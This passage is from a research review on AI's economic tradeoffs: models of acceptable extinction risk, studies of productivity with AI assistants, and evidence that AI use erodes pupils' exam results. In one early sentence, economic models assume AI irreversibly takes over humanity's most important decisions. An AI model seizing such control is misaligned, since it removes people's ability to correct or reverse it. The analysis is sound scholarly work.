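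A planner with a realistic aversion to risk would pay large sums to reduce even a small chance of extinction. If no amount of spending could remove the danger, the planner might prefer not to develop the technology. Growiec and Prettner find that this result reverses only if wellbeing can rise without limit as people get richer. Even a planner who accepts the risk on those grounds would pay a great deal to reduce it. They conclude that the world spends far too little on making AI safe. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion, even for people who care only about themselves.

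Growiec and Prettner assume that AI will take over the most important decisions and that people could not reverse this. Someone who doubts either assumption will see less danger in their scenarios. But they leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, which would add to the danger.

### Whether going faster could be safer

In all these models, AI's benefits come with added danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that there is usually no such tradeoff for technology as a whole, and that people who care about humanity's long-term survival should typically want faster progress.

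One argument for faster progress assumes that each level of technology has its own yearly risk of catastrophe. If that risk never falls towards zero, a catastrophe will happen eventually, however fast technology advances. If it does fall, humanity is passing through a dangerous period, and faster progress shortens it. If the period lasted 50 years with a risk of 0.5% a year, the total risk would be 1 − e^(−0.25), or about 22%. Getting through the same stages in 25 years would reduce it to about 12%. Stopping halfway would be the worst choice, because the risk at that stage would continue indefinitely.

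Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a reason to expect the danger to fall. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend more on safety. The yearly risk could therefore rise and then fall as technology advances, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Pollution has followed this pattern in some countries.

The argument works best when the danger comes from remaining at a risky stage, such as a world full of nuclear weapons, and less well when it comes from taking a new step. If building the first superintelligence carries a 10% risk whenever it happens, building it sooner doesn't change that risk, but never building it would avoid it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the effect of speed is ambiguous in such cases.

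Their main result also requires all technologies to speed up together. In one counterexample, protective measures improve on a fixed schedule while the dangerous technology accelerates, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero. AI could resemble this case if money from popular assistants sped up the development of more capable models while safety research took as long as before. Their argument is a good reason not to assume that slower is always safer, but it gives much weaker support for speeding up AI in particular.

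### The risk that today's assistants would justify

The benefits in these models are a 55-fold rise in consumption or centuries of extra life, which no current assistant provides. There is a much simpler way to compare the value people place on today's assistants with a risk of death.

American regulators use a figure called the value of a statistical life to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. That is the value the US Department of Transportation sets for 2025. *Standard RIA Values 2025* (HHS, 2025), from the US health department, explains that these figures come from estimates of what people would pay to reduce their own risk.

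In the March 2026 survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, American users wanted an average of $124.50 to give up AI tools for a month, or $1,494 for a year. Dividing by the official value of a life gives the yearly risk of death that would cancel out this benefit:

$1,494 / $14,200,000 ≈ 0.000105, or about 1 in 10,000

The median user wanted $11.40 a month, or about $137 a year, which corresponds to a risk of about 1 in 100,000.

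The lower of the two extinction risks in Jones's model, 1% a year, is about a hundred times the limit for the average user and a thousand times the limit for the median user. If running AI were that dangerous, today's assistants would not be nearly useful enough to justify the risk, and the case for accepting it would have to rest on much larger future benefits.

However, the benefits should be compared with the risk that using assistants *adds*, which may be far smaller than the total risk from AI. In the earlier invented example, subscribers' spending raises the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, so each subscriber faces an extra 1-in-1,000 chance of death. At the official value, avoiding that risk is worth $14,200, or nine and a half years of the average user's benefit. Nobody has measured how much subscribers' spending actually changes the risk.

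The limit of 1 in 10,000 is also too high in one respect, because it is based only on the user's own death. Perhaps one person in five worldwide uses an assistant, but everyone would share the risk of extinction. If non-users' lives count equally and they get nothing in return, the acceptable risk falls to about 1 in 50,000. Benefits to non-users would raise that limit, while any value placed on future generations would lower it.

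### Whose lives count, and who decides

Better measurement would narrow some of these disagreements, but others are about values. Bostrom's paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts people who could live in later centuries, so extinction would be a loss to them as well as to its victims. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes people who think extinction is bad only because of how it would happen from those who think the loss of the future makes it worse. A third group thinks extinction would be good.

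How long people should be willing to wait for superintelligence depends heavily on whether they count only existing people or future people too. If superintelligence could prevent all the deaths that now occur, about 62 million people would die during a year's delay who could have been saved. Someone who counts only existing people should accept that delay if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points, since this would save more than 62 million lives in expectation. Someone who takes the impersonal view, and gives equal weight to trillions of future people, should accept it even if it lowered the risk by only a tiny fraction of that amount. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on this view, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk.

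When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, some readers objected that existing people also care about what happens after they die, including whether their children are happy and the world continues. One reader pointed out that the paper's reasoning would have told earlier generations to stake everything on a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity might not have survived. Bostrom answered that the person-affecting view was one component of a more complex view, and not the one he would endorse overall. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* defends a focus closer to the present, arguing that AI policy does not need a different moral framework from housing, medicine or war.

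Giving more weight to future people can raise the acceptable risk as well as lower it. In Jones's second model (with γ = 2), it lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if AI brings infinite wealth but does not lengthen lives. If AI also halves the death rate, it raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too and the population would be larger. But this again assumes that people would never live that long without the risky AI. If safer research could achieve the same gains a century later, taking the risk would bring longer lives only a century sooner, while still endangering the whole future.

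Discounting the future can weaken or strengthen the case for accepting catastrophic risk. It weakens the case when the main reward is life centuries from now, but if life would become much better immediately after a successful AI launch, an impatient person has more reason to hurry. Some economists discount future consumption because people will probably be richer, which is easier to defend than treating someone's death as less important because it happens later.

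People who agreed on all of this might still disagree about who should decide. A heart patient chooses whether to have an operation, but a launch of superintelligence would affect everyone at once. Under Bostrom's timing formula, if safety work cuts the danger by a tenth each year, someone with 5 years to live should favour a launch at any risk below 65%, while someone with 70 years left should wait until the risk falls to 11%. Bostrom points out that giving priority to the worst off would often favour speed, since sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait. The harm from launching sooner would fall heavily on children, who have the most years to lose and no say in the decision.

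People's views also need not depend on their own life expectancy. Häggström wrote *Full speed ahead* at 58. In it he calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances and worries that AI could kill him before he turns 65. Bostrom replied to readers that analyzing the tradeoffs can be useful regardless of who ought to make the choice, and he expects "processes that are not morally optimal or maximally legitimate" to determine the outcome. Those processes currently include the decisions of a few companies and the spending of their customers. Paying a monthly fee for an assistant does not amount to accepting a risk of extinction on behalf of people who have never used one.

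## Does the work get done faster, and does the gain last?

People on every side of the debate mostly accept that AI assistants save time at work. Studies that time people with and without AI suggest they often do, but the gain varies with the worker, the task and the year of the study. Researchers know less about whether the gain lasts, because few studies have followed the same workers for more than a few months.

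### An assistant for customer-support staff

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024) studied 5,172 agents who answered customers' questions by online chat for a business software company. An AI assistant that ran on GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, suggested replies that agents could use, edit or ignore.

The company introduced the assistant to different agents at different times, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who did not yet. On average, the assistant raised the number of problems resolved per hour by 15%. The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more. The most skilled fifth did not clearly resolve more, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

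New agents also improved faster with the assistant. They initially resolved about 1.8 problems an hour. Those who had the assistant from the start reached 2.5 an hour in two months, compared with eight to ten months for those without it.

Occasional outages, which lasted from a few minutes to a few hours, let the researchers measure how agents worked without the assistant. Chats during outages were still 15% to 25% shorter than before the agents had the assistant, which suggests that agents had not merely come to depend on it. One month after getting the assistant, agents were not much faster during an outage than they had originally been, but after three months they were. This improvement appeared only among agents who had followed the suggestions closely. They may have learned by trying replies they would not have written themselves and seeing how customers reacted.

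The chats during outages are encouraging evidence that a gain can outlast the tool. But outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and customers who wrote during an outage may have had different problems from those who wrote at other times. The data included how long each chat lasted but not whether it solved the customer's problem. A few hours without the assistant also cannot show how much agents would remember after months without it.

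The best agents followed the suggestions more often over time, even though the suggestions slightly lowered the quality of their work. The company also used their conversations to train the assistant, so if these agents stopped devising their own answers, other agents might learn less from later versions. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found no sign of such a decline during the study.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a similar divide in a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. Using an AI assistant cut response times by about 12% for the lowest-ranked fifth of agents but lengthened them by about 9% for the top fifth. The share of the top agents' customers who came back within ten minutes also rose by 3.5 percentage points, which suggests that more of them left without a solution.

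### From a slowdown to a probable speed-up in programming

In early 2025, AI slowed down some experienced programmers. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

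Across 246 tasks, the programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

The size of the slowdown was uncertain, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Lijo (2026) reanalysed the data in *Counting the Bandages* and found a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on how the tasks are averaged. Lijo also calculated that AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. This range is wide because the programmers did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so nobody knows how long the same task would have taken under the other condition.

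Becker and colleagues warned that their result might not apply to other work or later models, and programmers now use far more capable systems. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, including ten from the first trial, but by then many people did not want to work without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that some programmers declined to take part, and that between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do unaided. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

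These refusals probably make AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a programmer has two equally long sets of tasks, and AI halves the time for one set but saves nothing on the other. If the programmer submits only the second set, the trial will show no benefit, although AI saves a quarter of the time overall.

For the tasks that people did submit, AI cut the time by 18% among the returning programmers and by 4% among the new ones. Neither result was statistically significant, and both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown. METR (2026) concluded that AI probably now speeds programmers up, but that the trial is only weak evidence of how much.

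METR has since tried other methods, including a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 (METR 2026). The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. For the value of their work, the medians were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed can rise more than value because AI makes it quick to do things that were barely worth doing before, such as building an interactive chart for a minor project. METR's own staff, who probably remembered the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people claimed gains of tenfold or more. METR could check the public work of two of them, and it judged that both had overstated their gains.

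In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, every participant used AI, so nobody had to work without it. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training models run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot does not show how much either model helps compared with working unaided.

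METR also spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The pace could be from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the estimate is roughly right, the acceleration is good for the company's productivity but worrying for people who think that safety research needs more time.

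### Less effort can feel like less time

The programmers in METR's first trial misjudged their own speed, and other people do too. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested for the same mistake on everyday tasks such as naming Olympic medallists or summarising an article. In a study with 1,237 American participants, some predicted how long the tasks would take, while others did them alone or with GPT-4o.

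People predicted how long tasks would take without AI with an average error of less than three seconds, while tasks with AI took nearly a minute longer than predicted. They expected AI to save 69 seconds per task, but on average it saved no clear amount of time. It saved 26 seconds on the harder tasks and no measurable time on the easy ones. On a logic problem, people using AI took almost two minutes longer than those working alone, partly because the model's answers were long and hard to follow.

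Participants found the work easier with AI, rating the effort 0.61 points lower on a seven-point scale. Yu and colleagues suggest that people mistake saving effort for saving time. All the tasks took less than five minutes, so the study does not show whether people misjudge a day's work in the same way. The finding is still a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them. Less effort is a real benefit, however, and may explain part of the amount users would want to be paid to go without AI.

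Even accurate time measurements can mislead if people save time by checking less. Lijo gives an example in which two analysts use AI to draft a page of company figures, and each draft contains two errors. One analyst checks the draft and finishes in 34 minutes, while the other trusts it and finishes in six. The second analyst appears to have saved 28 minutes, but someone else will have to deal with the mistakes.

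Lijo proposes calculating how costly a mistake must be before it cancels out the time saved:

break-even cost of a mistake = minutes saved per task ÷ extra mistakes per task

If AI saves 18 minutes per task but leads to three extra mistakes per hundred tasks, it is worth using only if the average mistake takes less than ten hours to fix (18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes). This could easily be true of a typo on a slide, but not of a wrong figure that a company's board relies on.

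Counting the time spent checking AI output can greatly change the measured speedup. OpenAI said in 2025 that leading models could complete the tasks in GDPval, its test of professional work, roughly 100 times faster than experts. Its researchers estimated that GPT-5 made the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast once they included the time for an expert to review each answer and redo the failures. Newer models fail less often, but somebody still has to spend time checking their work unless errors become rare enough to ignore.

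### Why gains on tasks can disappear in the totals

Controlled trials usually show larger gains than studies of ordinary workplaces. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, reports gains of 20% to 60% in randomised trials and 15% to 30% in field experiments, with generally smaller gains in natural experiments, where researchers observe changes they did not arrange. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, suggests that trials show larger gains partly because they assign narrow tasks, prompt people to use AI and often train them, while most workers have to find out for themselves where it helps.

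The most detailed evidence on workers' pay comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of earnings and hours. The survey covered eleven occupations especially exposed to AI, including accounting, teaching and software development. The researchers compared workers who had adopted chatbots with similar workers who had not, before and after ChatGPT appeared.

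Two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbots had made no detectable difference to average earnings or recorded hours, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2%. This held even for people who used chatbots daily and reported large benefits. Users in the 2024 Danish survey reported saving about 2.8% of their work hours, according to *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025), and 85% of users spent the saved time on other work tasks. If they still work for just as long, their recorded hours should not fall.

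Workers may have produced more without earning more, but Humlum and Vestergaard could not check this because they had no financial data on the firms after 2022. Some users gained by moving into better-paid occupations, but too few to raise the average. The records also end in December 2024, before the large improvements in AI of the past two years.

More recent surveys of companies are mixed. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports productivity gains in a survey of nearly 750 executives, with the largest gains in finance and high-skill services. But in a McKinsey survey published in August 2026, only 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on profit. A company can become more productive without becoming more profitable if competition forces it to pass the savings on to customers.

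Syverson (2026) finds convincing evidence from some individual businesses that AI has raised productivity, but concludes that nobody can yet be certain whether it has done so across the whole economy, or by how much.

Gains on individual tasks are much larger than the total gain, largely because people do most of their work without AI. In the US survey that Nordqvist reported for May 2026, workers used AI for 6.3% of their hours and saved time equal to 2.2%. The same tasks would have taken about 8.5% of hours without AI, so AI cut the time they took by about a quarter. Even if workers had turned all the saved time into extra output, this would have added only about 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth since ChatGPT appeared, which is hard to detect among ordinary fluctuations.

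The economist Daron Acemoglu used similar reasoning to forecast that AI would add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth across a whole economy over ten years. As *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) explains, his method combines the share of tasks that AI can affect with the saving on each. The method is sound for small changes, but the forecast depends on how many tasks AI can do and how well it does them, and both have increased quickly.

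Another reason is that speeding up one part of a job leaves the rest to be done. In its analysis of AI's effect on researchers, METR (2026) uses this formula for the overall gain:

*U* = [*βg*^(*σ*−1) + (1 − *β*)]^(1/(*σ*−1))

Here *β* is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI, and *g* is how many times faster AI makes the coding. The last term, *σ*, measures how easily extra code can substitute for other work, such as choosing which experiment to run. If coding takes up a quarter of the job, the formula gives these overall gains:

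| Can extra code substitute for other work? | Coding becomes 2 times faster | Coding becomes 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (*σ* = 0) | 1.14 times | 1.29 times |
| To some extent (*σ* = 1, as a limit) | 1.19 times | 1.78 times |
| Easily (*σ* = 2) | 1.25 times | 3.25 times |

If code cannot substitute for anything else, even instant coding would make the researcher only 1.33 times as productive. If it can substitute easily, the researcher can reorganise the job around what AI does well and gain far more. METR considers a range of values for how easily code can substitute because nobody knows which one fits AI research.

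Companies may also need years to reorganise, as factories did with electricity. Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, attribute the productivity gains from AI investment to reusable knowledge that firms build up through experience. If other firms have yet to build up such knowledge, today's totals may understate the eventual benefit. But the delay does not guarantee a large benefit later, and it also gives any harm to workers' skills more time to develop.

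### When workers without AI are no longer a fair comparison

Repeated use can also distort the results of a careful trial. Bondi and Johnson (2026), discussed by Aouad and colleagues, argue that standard estimates can overstate AI's net benefit when skills erode or workers learn from one another.

In the earlier invented example where the assistant doesn't change, the worker produces 100 units in the fourth year, the same as before AI, but would produce only 85 if the assistant were taken away. A trial that switched the assistant on and off that year would measure a gain of 15 units, even though the worker produces no more than if they had never had the assistant.

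Learning between colleagues can make the error larger. If experienced staff lose skill through using AI, they have less to teach colleagues who do not use it, so the comparison group gets worse too. Such learning can also cause the opposite error. In a support centre, agents with an assistant might pass on good answers to agents without one, which would make the assistant look less useful than it is.

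METR's second trial may contain both kinds of error. Programmers held back the tasks on which AI would have helped most, which lowers the estimate. But one participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. If the programmers had become slower at unaided work, that would raise the estimate, and the trial cannot separate the two effects.

The people who trust present gains have the stronger case on whether AI speeds up many kinds of work today. The gains for novices are well supported, and METR itself now thinks that AI probably speeds up programmers. But they have much less evidence that users' own estimates are reliable, or that a large gain on one task means an equally large gain for the firm.

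The evidence on speed does not settle whether the gain lasts. According to a Brookings essay, productivity studies concentrate on routine work and are not designed to detect a loss of expertise. METR did study experts, but it measured how long they took, not whether their judgement was fading. The outages of the customer-support assistant provide more direct evidence, which counts against the assumption in Caosun and Aral's model that AI use always reduces skill on balance. However, that assistant showed agents good replies and left them to run the conversation. People may learn much less from an assistant that does the whole task for them.

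## Do people keep their skills when the assistant is taken away?

Many pupils use AI for homework and then sit closed-book exams without it, so each exam tests what they can do when the assistant is taken away. Exam results cannot show whether pupils lost a skill (deskilling) or never learned it. Most of the good evidence comes from students and other learners, so it mainly concerns skills that people fail to develop. There is much less evidence about experienced workers.

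### Thirty months of exam results in a Chinese county

The largest study, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), covers 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12, about 90% of those enrolled in one county in central China. It combines 30 months of school records with a survey that asked pupils when they first used generative AI. The pupils chose their own tools, mostly general assistants such as Doubao and DeepSeek. Almost none used AI in September 2022, but about 80% did by June 2025.

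Because pupils started in different months, the researchers could compare each group of new users with pupils who never adopted AI:

effect = (adopters' change since the month before they started) − (never-adopters' change over the same months)

Suppose a group of pupils' average score falls from 100 to 85 in the six months after they start using AI, while the average among pupils who never use it rises from 100 to 102. The estimated effect of AI is then −15 − 2 = −17 points. The actual results follow, with scores as a percentage of the average among pupils not yet using AI.

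| Outcome | Change after adopting AI |
|---|---|
| Homework scores | up 18% |
| Time per homework assignment | down from 64 to 45 minutes |
| Monthly closed-book exams | down 20% |
| High-school entrance exam | down 24% |
| College entrance exam | down 18% |

The first three rows describe pupils six to ten months after they started using AI. The loss on monthly exams grew for about six months and then levelled off. The entrance-exam figures apply only to pupils who had started at least two years earlier, while the average loss among all AI users was about 7%. A slower decline on entrance exams makes sense because they cover several years of work. A pupil who first used AI in January 2025 had learned most of the material before then.

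The estimate that the harm builds up over two years comes from comparing pupils who started using the assistant at different times, because the researchers could not track the same pupil's entrance-exam score from year to year. Early adopters tended to have better marks already, and pupils with better marks lost more, so the comparison may slightly exaggerate how much the harm grows with time.

Losses were larger among pupils who used AI more. Those who reported up to an hour of use a week lost 5% on monthly exams, while those who reported five hours or more lost 30%. The strongest third of pupils lost 24% and the weakest third 16%. The average loss was 27% in social science subjects, 22% in science and mathematics, 17% in English and 9% in Chinese.

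### Whether AI caused the fall

Pupils had to report when they started using AI, in some cases more than two years later. Their teachers told them to check the registration dates in their apps, but Strömberg and colleagues could not confirm that the pupils did. Marks did not start falling before the reported dates, as they should have if many pupils had given dates that were too late. Dates that were too early would make the harm appear to build up more slowly, but would not change its eventual size.

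More worryingly, some pupils may have blamed AI for a bad term and dated their first use to the start of that term, which could make AI look harmful even if it wasn't. However, completion times, which the homework platform recorded automatically, also fell sharply after the dates pupils gave. Faulty memories would not explain that drop.

The method also assumes parallel trends, meaning that without AI, adopters' marks would have changed in the same way as never-adopters' marks. Before adoption, the two groups' average exam scores moved together and differed by only about 0.2%. But something else could have happened to pupils around the time they started using AI. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes gives the example of parents leaving home for work, which might both lower a child's marks and lead the child to use AI.

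Strömberg and colleagues reply that a fall of 20% within six months is extremely rare without AI. Only five pupils who were not using it had a fall that large, so family troubles are very unlikely to explain the whole effect, though they could explain a small part. The evidence from entrance exams is weaker because the researchers could not check whether the two groups had been following parallel trends on them.

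Henkel (2026), in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, adds that the paper gives little insight into exam quality. Teachers write the monthly exams and could have changed them as more pupils used AI. But the loss was about 23%, close to the main result, on exams that every school in the county shared.

The size of the effect is harder to accept. A 20% fall on the monthly exams equals 1.4 standard deviations (SD), enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 8th. The losses on entrance exams were 1.3 and 1.5 SD. Demombynes calls the monthly figure extraordinarily large by the standards of education research and compares it with a 0.31 SD gain from AI tutoring in Nigeria.

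Strömberg and colleagues explain that the effects are large partly because they are measured in standard deviations (SD) of pupils' average marks. Each average covers seven to nine subjects, and averages vary less than marks in one subject because a pupil who is weak in history may be strong in physics. The same fall in marks therefore equals more standard deviations. When measured against the spread of marks in a single subject, the effects are about half as large. In mathematics, for example, the loss was 0.84 SD, which would still move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 20th.

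The study provides strong evidence that unsupervised AI use harmed learning in this county. How much it harms learning elsewhere is far less certain, and Demombynes calls for many more studies in other places.

### Homework that takes too little time

Pupils who did not use AI generally needed at least 50 minutes for an assignment. Among those who had used AI for more than five months, 81% took less time. Their homework marks were about what one would expect the AI tools themselves to get, but their exam marks were very low. Strömberg and colleagues conclude that these pupils were outsourcing their homework.

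AI users who still spent 50 to 65 minutes on an assignment scored about as well on exams as non-users who took equally long. Their homework scores were higher, which suggests that they were using AI for the work. They had been about average before they started using AI, so they were not just the best pupils.

This does not prove that making everyone spend 50 minutes on homework would solve the problem. Nobody assigned pupils to take longer, and those who did may have had stricter parents or known better how to learn with AI. The time saved, roughly two to three hours a week or 5% to 6% of total study time, also seems too small to account for the whole loss. This may be because homework is unusually valuable practice, or because the same pupils were outsourcing other schoolwork too.

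Some American data fit the same pattern. FutureEd reports that students on ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, are spending less time on each problem, though they would be expected to spend more if they used AI mainly as a tutor.

In the Chinese county, the harm to each user shrank over time. Pupils who had used AI for five months scored about 25% lower in early 2023 but about 16% lower in June 2025. The harm shrank by a similar amount among pupils who had all started in October 2022, so a different kind of pupil adopting AI later did not cause the change. Pupils or teachers may have been adapting, and if so, this supports the view that people can correct harms as they appear, though most of the loss remained after more than two years. But the county's total loss grew because more pupils used AI. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that AI lowered the average score of all pupils by 3.4%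 over the first two school years and by 9.9% by June 2025.

Teachers and parents may not notice the problem. A teacher usually sees marks in only one subject, where large falls are more common and so less likely to stand out, and parents see excellent homework. Among AI users with above-average homework marks, higher homework marks went with worse exam results, so homework had become a poor proxy for learning.

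### Trials that remove the assistant

Randomised trials avoid the uncertainty about why pupils started using AI, but most are short. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) compared three groups among about 1,000 Turkish high-school students practising mathematics. One group used an assistant that gave direct answers, much as ChatGPT does, another used one that gave hints prepared by teachers, and the third practised without AI.

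Students with the ordinary assistant did 48% better than the group without AI during practice, but 17% worse in the closed-book exam that followed. Students with the hint-giving tutor did 127% better during practice and about as well as the group without AI in the exam. The hints prevented most of the harm, but the improvement in practice did not lead to a clear gain in learning. Students who did worse in the exam did not realise they had learned less.

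The 17% loss in Turkey looks similar to the 20% loss in China, and Strömberg and colleagues cite the Turkish figure to support the size of their own. But percentages depend on how hard a test is, so similar percentages may not mean similar losses of learning. The Turkish loss also appeared within a single 90-minute session, whereas the Chinese loss took months. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that it took longer because pupils with general-purpose tools needed time to learn how to outsource their work.

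Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar loss among programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library, and let half of them use an AI assistant. In a quiz shortly afterwards, the engineers who had used AI scored 50% on average, against 67% for the others. They had finished the tasks slightly faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. Those who learned most with AI tended to ask it for explanations. The trial was small, and it measured how well people learned something new, not whether they forgot what they already knew.

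AI help may also make people quicker to give up. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), American adults solved fraction problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave both groups three more problems. People who had used the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

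The exclusion rule in that experiment probably made the group without AI look better. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. As a result, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it.

Liu and colleagues corrected this in a second experiment by testing everyone before the AI became available. Among the 585 people they kept, those who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for those who had not. This difference was less than half as large as before but still statistically significant. The difference in skipping was no longer significant overall. The results also varied with how people had used the AI.

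| Use of AI | Share of the AI group | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for direct answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not used, though available | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| No access (comparison group) | – | 77% | 7% |

These groups had done about equally well before the experiment, but people chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task. Participants also received the same pay however many problems they solved, so they had little reason to persist. A student who needs to pass an exam might try harder.

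People attempted the final problems within minutes of losing the AI, so the experiments show an immediate drop in performance but not whether it was permanent. A trial by Barcaui (2025) found a longer-lasting loss. About six weeks later, Brazilian business students who had studied with ChatGPT remembered 11 percentage points less (0.68 SD) than those who had studied without it. A blog post about the trial, *the word permanent isnt in the paper* (2026), cautions that six weeks is not permanent and that the result may not apply to other subjects or other ways of using AI.

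### When an ordinary assistant helps people learn

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite with an ordinary version of ChatGPT. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on that topic. They chose at random which students could use AI. Everyone then took a five-question test without AI or other help.

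Students who could use AI scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 SD) higher than those who couldn't, or about one more correct answer for every three students. A week later they still scored 5.1 points higher, about three quarters of the original gain. Their essays written with AI were only slightly better than other students' essays. But when everyone wrote another essay without AI a week later, the students who had previously had access wrote more clearly and stayed closer to the question.

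The students with AI spent 12% less time on writing but 10% more on reading and searching for information, and they enjoyed the work more. They did not spend less time learning, whereas the Chinese pupils finished early. The American students also knew that a test was coming and that they would earn more if they did well, which gave them a reason to use AI to understand the subject instead of just to complete the essay.

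About half of the AI users in the trial mainly worked with the assistant, for example by asking it to explain concepts, and they kept their gains on the knowledge test a week later. About a third mainly had it do the work for them. Their first essays were better, but the improvement disappeared once they had to write without it. Students chose how to use the AI, as in the experiments with fractions, so the comparison cannot prove that their approach caused the difference.

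The trial measured one task over one week at a single selective college. It does not show what would happen if the same students used AI for every assignment for two years. But it is good evidence against the claim that ordinary assistants always reduce learning unless developers restrict them.

### Trials of AI tutors

Developers can also build tutors that ask questions and withhold answers. In an earlier trial, which Strömberg and colleagues cite, Harvard physics students learned more in less time with a specially designed tutor than in an active-learning class. Three trials from 2026 tested tutors in ordinary teaching, with very different results.

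Teachers in Sierra Leone led pupils in using Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks. Google DeepMind (2026) reports in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* that mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress. Stronger pupils gained the most. Google was testing its own product, so an independent replication would be valuable.

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy, an online learning service, with an AI tutor. The gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor. Students rarely used the tutor, so the trial provides little evidence of how well it would work for regular users.

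*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, October 2026), which is separate from the research on fractions and persistence, compared sections of the same courses taught by 30 instructors at a US university. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. The result shows that adding an AI tutor to a course can do harm, but it is not a pure test of how students perform once the tutor is taken away, because course grades often include coursework as well as exams.

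### What separates good results from bad

The most consistent difference between learners who keep their skills and those who don't is whether they still do the thinking. The Turkish trial is the best evidence for this because it randomized who received answers and who received hints. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 adults solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period when some could get AI help at a small cost. People who spent more of their time reasoning alone improved more, and the number of requests for help did not predict improvement once the researchers accounted for this.

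The experiment by Wu and colleagues gives only weak evidence that access to AI itself reduced learning. People with cheap AI improved less than those with none, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. However, assisted performance was a misleading guide to what people could do alone. Predictions of later unaided results, based on the middle period, were too high for people who had used AI.

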